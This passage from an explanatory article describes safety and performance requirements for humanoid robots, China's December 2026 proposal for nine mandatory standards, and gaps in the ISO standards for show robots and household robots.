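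Several of the other figures measure performance rather than safety. For example, the robot should pick up rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time and update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. Those updates help it balance but don't show where people are. The software must also extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy, which allows one error in 20. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the centre that led the drafting of the movement standard, describes the figures as minimums.

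On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed starting work on nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including standards for electrical and mechanical safety, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). It invited comments from 3 to 9 December. Binding requirements are still some way off.

One of the nine covers ethical design and would require a robot to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). Xinhua also reports that humanoids are quickly entering home care, elderly care and childcare, so some people will live with these robots before the mandatory rules exist.

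### Robots that fall between the rules

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that standards were lagging behind the technology. The gap is widest for new kinds of robot that work among the public.

The show robots that kicked children illustrate the clearest gap in these standards. ISO 10218 doesn't apply in places open to the public, such as amusement parks and museums, and neither will ISO 25785-1. ISO 13482 mainly covers servant robots, physical assistants and person carriers, and a robot that performs martial arts doesn't fit easily into any of these types. The new edition of ISO 13482 may include such robots, because it extends to commercial services. Until then, organisers can hold a show without meeting any of these standards' requirements for detecting the audience.

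A household humanoid is in a somewhat better position because it can count as a mobile servant under ISO 13482. But the published edition dates from 2014, long before vision-language-action models let robots attempt chores their makers had never tested. A robot's makers can list "closing a door" as a task and analyse its hazards, but they can't do this for every request an owner might invent.

General product safety and liability laws may still apply to these robots, but they usually don't specify what a robot has to detect. American law requires a second safeguard on powered garage doors, but no such rule covers a robot that pushes an ordinary door shut, so its maker has to think of the hinge gap independently.
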